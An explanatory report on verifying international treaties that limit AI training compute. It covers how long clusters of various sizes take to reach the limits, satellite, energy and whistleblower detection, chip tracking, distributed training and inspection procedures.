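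time to reach a limit = limit in FLOP / (H100-equivalents × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5)

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (banned) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

Anyone with 16 chips could secretly reach the lower limit in a week, but would need two years to reach the banned level. To enforce the lower limit, other countries would have to find clusters only slightly larger than 16 chips. Scher and colleagues think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

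### Five ways to watch without permission

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists five methods that a country could use without the other side's approval. Each has a precedent in another field.

| Method | What it could reveal | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Cooling equipment, waste heat | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses satellite images to check states' declarations and plan inspections | A state can hide or disguise a site |
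| Whistleblowers | Secret sites and secret training runs | The US securities regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties | A state can isolate its staff or keep the team small |
| Energy monitoring | Large, unexplained power use | Economists have compared China's reported growth with its energy use | Other industries use as much power |
| Customs data | Unexplained imports of chips | US officials check how foreign buyers use American arms | Chips made at home never cross a border |
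| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of hardware | A bank's report of suspicious transactions exposed an international bribery scheme | Buyers can hide behind other companies |

Remote sensing, customs data and financial intelligence can help locate machines but don't show what they compute. A site's energy use can give a rough estimate of how much computation it performs, which might expose a very large violation. Only a whistleblower could report that a particular training run took place and how big it was.

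Paying informants has worked well in finance. In 2016, three people who revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money shared $83 million after the bank settled for $415 million. But their country's laws protected them. An engineer who tells a foreign government about a secret state project takes a much greater risk. The draft treaty would therefore require countries to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which nuclear treaties don't do.

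Treaties can also protect monitoring methods. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's national technical means. Scher and colleagues borrow this language in their draft, which also forbids deliberate concealment that would impede such monitoring. This ban wouldn't stop a government determined to cheat, but it would make the concealment a violation even if nobody could prove what was hidden. Scher and colleagues still don't think national technical means could detect every dangerous violation, so they add inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

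### How small a site satellites can find

In a July 2026 paper, Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a hidden site must be before each detection method fails to find it. A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and usually needs an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, like the equipment Epoch AI measured at Horinger. But the building could cover as little as 2,000 square meters. A row of cooling towers beside a building that small would look unusual, since in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings of 18,500 square meters or less have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

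A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container, and their cooling looks like ordinary air conditioning.

Electricity records become less useful in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 MW, which is few enough for an intelligence agency to examine one by one. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much around the clock, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers draw more than 0.1 MW, the power needed for 100 H100s. Many ordinary businesses also draw that much.

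Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites above 10 MW if nobody is hiding them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. Their main evidence is a test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

Four sites are too few to establish a detection limit. A program that could find half of all small sites would miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample had no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection might start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

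False alarms also matter. If analysts ran such a program on 100,000 industrial buildings in one country and it wrongly flagged 1% of them, they would have 1,000 false alarms to investigate. The draft treaty allows only 20 inspections of suspicious sites per country each year, so the analysts would need other evidence to decide which 20 to visit.

How much computing power a 10 MW site holds also depends on its chips. 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 21 MW at Horinger's ratio of computing to IT power, and about 9 MW at Colossus 2's. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation chips perform per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continues for five years, a 10 MW site will hold about ten times as much computing power as it does now without being any easier to see.

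All of these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be hard to conceal. This estimate is mostly a judgment, and they describe it as very uncertain.

### What a hidden site could train

These sizes are far above the treaty's limit. Satellites would probably miss a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents even if its owner did nothing to hide it, and that site could exceed the ban's 10^24 FLOP threshold in 12 days. A concealed site with 10,000 could do so in 28 hours and complete about 300 such runs in a year.

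Finding a site also doesn't show whether it complies. Under the same assumptions, the three buildings running at Horinger could perform 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half hours, and Colossus 2 could in about 15 minutes. Satellite images wouldn't reveal either run, and a foreign government will rarely have a meter close enough to detect the pattern that training produces in a site's power use.

A country relying on national technical means alone therefore couldn't police a limit of 10^24 FLOP. It would have a better chance of policing a higher limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten list several proposals for one. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) both set the limit at 10^27 FLOP.

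| Ban | Proposed by | Time to reach it with 10,000 H100-equivalents | With 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 1.2 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 3.2 years | 117 days |

With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a state with a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need more than three years to exceed it, which would give other countries time to find the site. A site ten times as large could still exceed the limit in four months. But a limit that high would have allowed every model on Epoch AI's list of the largest models up to mid-2025, so it would do little for anyone who thinks models of that size are already dangerous.

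Negotiators faced a similar choice over nuclear tests in 1963. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, explains that seismographs couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have required inspectors. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. In 1974 the two countries agreed to cap those tests at 150 kilotons.

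Scher and colleagues cite the 1963 treaty as a precedent for registering the largest clusters first and moving on to smaller ones as detection improves. But they point out that a gradual start gives states more time to hide chips.

### Whether several weak methods are enough

Some people are more optimistic because the newest models need so much computing power. Daley calls a large frontier run "a reasonably visible industrial event" that requires chips, power and coordination. Scher and colleagues note that even public satellite images show the transmission lines that supply smelters and other industrial sites with similar power needs. They think states probably don't have large secret AI data centers today.

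This argument works well for models at the frontier. With 10,000 hidden H100s, a state would need about a year and a half to match the 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok-3. By then, other developers would probably be well ahead. But if the compute needed for a given result keeps falling by a factor of three a year, a state that started a year later could train an equally capable model on the same chips in about six months.

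*Verification methods for international AI agreements* argues that several imperfect methods can work together like slices of Swiss cheese, with one covering the holes in another. Suppose that each of the five methods had a 30% chance of exposing a hidden site, and that the methods failed independently. The chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

For a large site, this is fairly convincing. Building one takes construction crews, chip purchases, a power supply and a lot of money, and these leave traces in different places. Baker and colleagues add that hiding a site from one detection method can expose it to another. For example, a state trying to hide a data center from satellites may need specialist contractors, and one of them may talk.

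A small site is harder to find by every method, because it has fewer employees, uses less power and costs less. If each method had a 5% chance of success, all five together would have about a 23% chance of finding the site. That risk might deter a cautious government from cheating, but it wouldn't reassure its rivals.

### Tracking chips instead of searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating on chips, partly because small data centers are so hard to find. They estimate that 5,000 H100s use about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and that a state could probably hide a site of that size. They add that more than 80% of data center power goes to work other than AI. Inspectors searching for data centers would therefore visit many buildings with no AI chips, including some that house classified government networks.

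They also argue that very few companies can make AI chips. Fewer than 20 factories are involved, so inspectors could monitor production much more easily than they could search a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If every new chip were registered when it left the factory, and inspectors could track it from then on, countries would only have to search for chips made before the treaty.

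Many AI chips already have unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of them, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s, 1% of them could break the 10^24 FLOP ban in little more than a day. The draft treaty would have each country locate its existing chips through compulsory reporting, sales records, interviews and inspections, and other countries would then check the results. This is expected to take about two years for the smallest clusters that have to register.

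Chip tracking also needs far more cooperation than satellite monitoring does. The US government can ask Nvidia for its sales records, but Huawei's records are in China. Outside estimates of Huawei's sales are too rough to reveal a few thousand missing chips. To keep an accurate count, other countries would need inspectors or cameras at Chinese factories, and China would want the same access elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data center construction, but relying more on chip tracking.

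### Training spread over many sites

Spreading a training run over many small sites weakens any method that looks for large ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says it is unclear whether such training can keep up with the frontier, but warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. It also discusses the more skeptical view of a researcher named Mueller, who argues that regulating AI compute as a general capability would require total control over distributed computing, and that this is unrealistic at best.

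MIRI has changed its draft in response. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the original rule counted only a cluster's speed. The new version also requires registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In a simulation, this change nearly doubled the cost of a secret training run at frontier scale and multiplied the number of sites it needed by five. These figures are uncertain because the simulation extrapolates from published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried.

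MIRI argues that such an operation would be hard to keep secret because a state would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. Any technician could report the operation, and inspectors who found one site might find evidence leading to others. Chip tracking would also make secrecy harder, because the state would first have to keep a very large number of chips out of the register.

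These replies seem stronger against frontier-scale training than against a run just above the treaty's limit. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs far fewer chips than a frontier run, so fewer people would know about it.

*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests several other responses. Governments could lower the maximum size of an unregistered cluster, but this would make tracking harder and more intrusive. They could ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though a skilled adversary might evade this. They could also assign the search to intelligence agencies, which is the only one of these options a country could pursue in a rival's territory without permission.

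### Checks that need access

Baker and colleagues rank satellite images below their six main approaches because a state could get around them even if analysts did everything well. They think any one of the six, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. One could use security features inside the chips to record what the chips do. Two use equipment outside the chips, one to intercept the data that chips exchange and the other to measure physical quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence.

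The technical checks aren't ready, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent them until researchers solve several hard problems. Checks that rely on people could start much sooner, because training a frontier model involves so many of them. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google 1,254 to Gemini. These lists probably omit many others who would know something, such as construction and maintenance workers. A state could try to limit the risk of a leak by using a small, carefully vetted team, which will become easier as AI does more of the engineering.

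Verifying the draft's ban on research depends even more on people, because satellites can't detect a better algorithm. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. They concede that a handful of people using ordinary computers could be very hard to detect.

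*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that countries cannot yet verify rules about what data centers compute, which include limits on training, but could after five years of serious effort. It finds that countries could already verify many other AI agreements, such as those to pool resources for a joint project or, within political limits, to share chips or knowledge about AI risks.

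That "Yes" also depends on extensive access. Each country would inspect the hardware in the other's data centers and then monitor it continuously. The machines would produce cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix a record of the data and programs a computer used without revealing them. The countries would also jointly build a neutral data center, where they could check the real data and programs against those codes without either side seeing the other's secrets. Some AI chips already have security features that could support such a system, but nobody has built a complete one.

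Harack and colleagues find that national technical means are of limited use for learning what another country's computers are doing. They still consider these means crucial for catching incomplete declarations, because a state that leaves a data center off its list has to worry that a satellite or an informant will reveal it.

### Inspections that start with outside evidence

Outside evidence can also help inspectors decide where to go. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. In one case, intelligence about undeclared plutonium production in North Korea led the IAEA to demand a special inspection, which North Korea refused. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to request an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, and Scher and colleagues based their own inspection procedure on this rule.

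The draft requires a country to let inspectors in within 24 hours of a decision to inspect. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish most of a banned training run in that time. But an unregistered cluster of that size would itself violate the treaty, so inspectors would only need to find the machines to prove a violation. That is much easier than proving what the machines had computed.

The decision to inspect is a bigger obstacle, because it requires consensus in the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. As the treaty is written, either country could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but a government could also have an innocent reason for it.

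Daley explains that governments might refuse inspections because checking whether a data center is following the rules may also reveal how many chips a country has, which sites do military work and how a leading company trains its models. Governments therefore try to restrict access, but this leaves more doubt about compliance, which critics of the treaty can use to demand more intrusive inspections. The same problem arose in 1963, when inspections for nuclear tests would also have created opportunities for espionage.

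Daley considers a less ambitious agreement, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and allow some monitoring but could continue developing AI. A country might accept this if it cared more about avoiding surprises than about stopping its rival. It would still need to learn of an undeclared run before the other country finished training and copied the model. Daley recommends that experts from both countries start testing monitoring methods together before negotiating positions become fixed. The scientists who did this for nuclear tests worked for two decades on ideas that became part of the 1996 test ban treaty, and Daley thinks AI monitoring must be developed faster.
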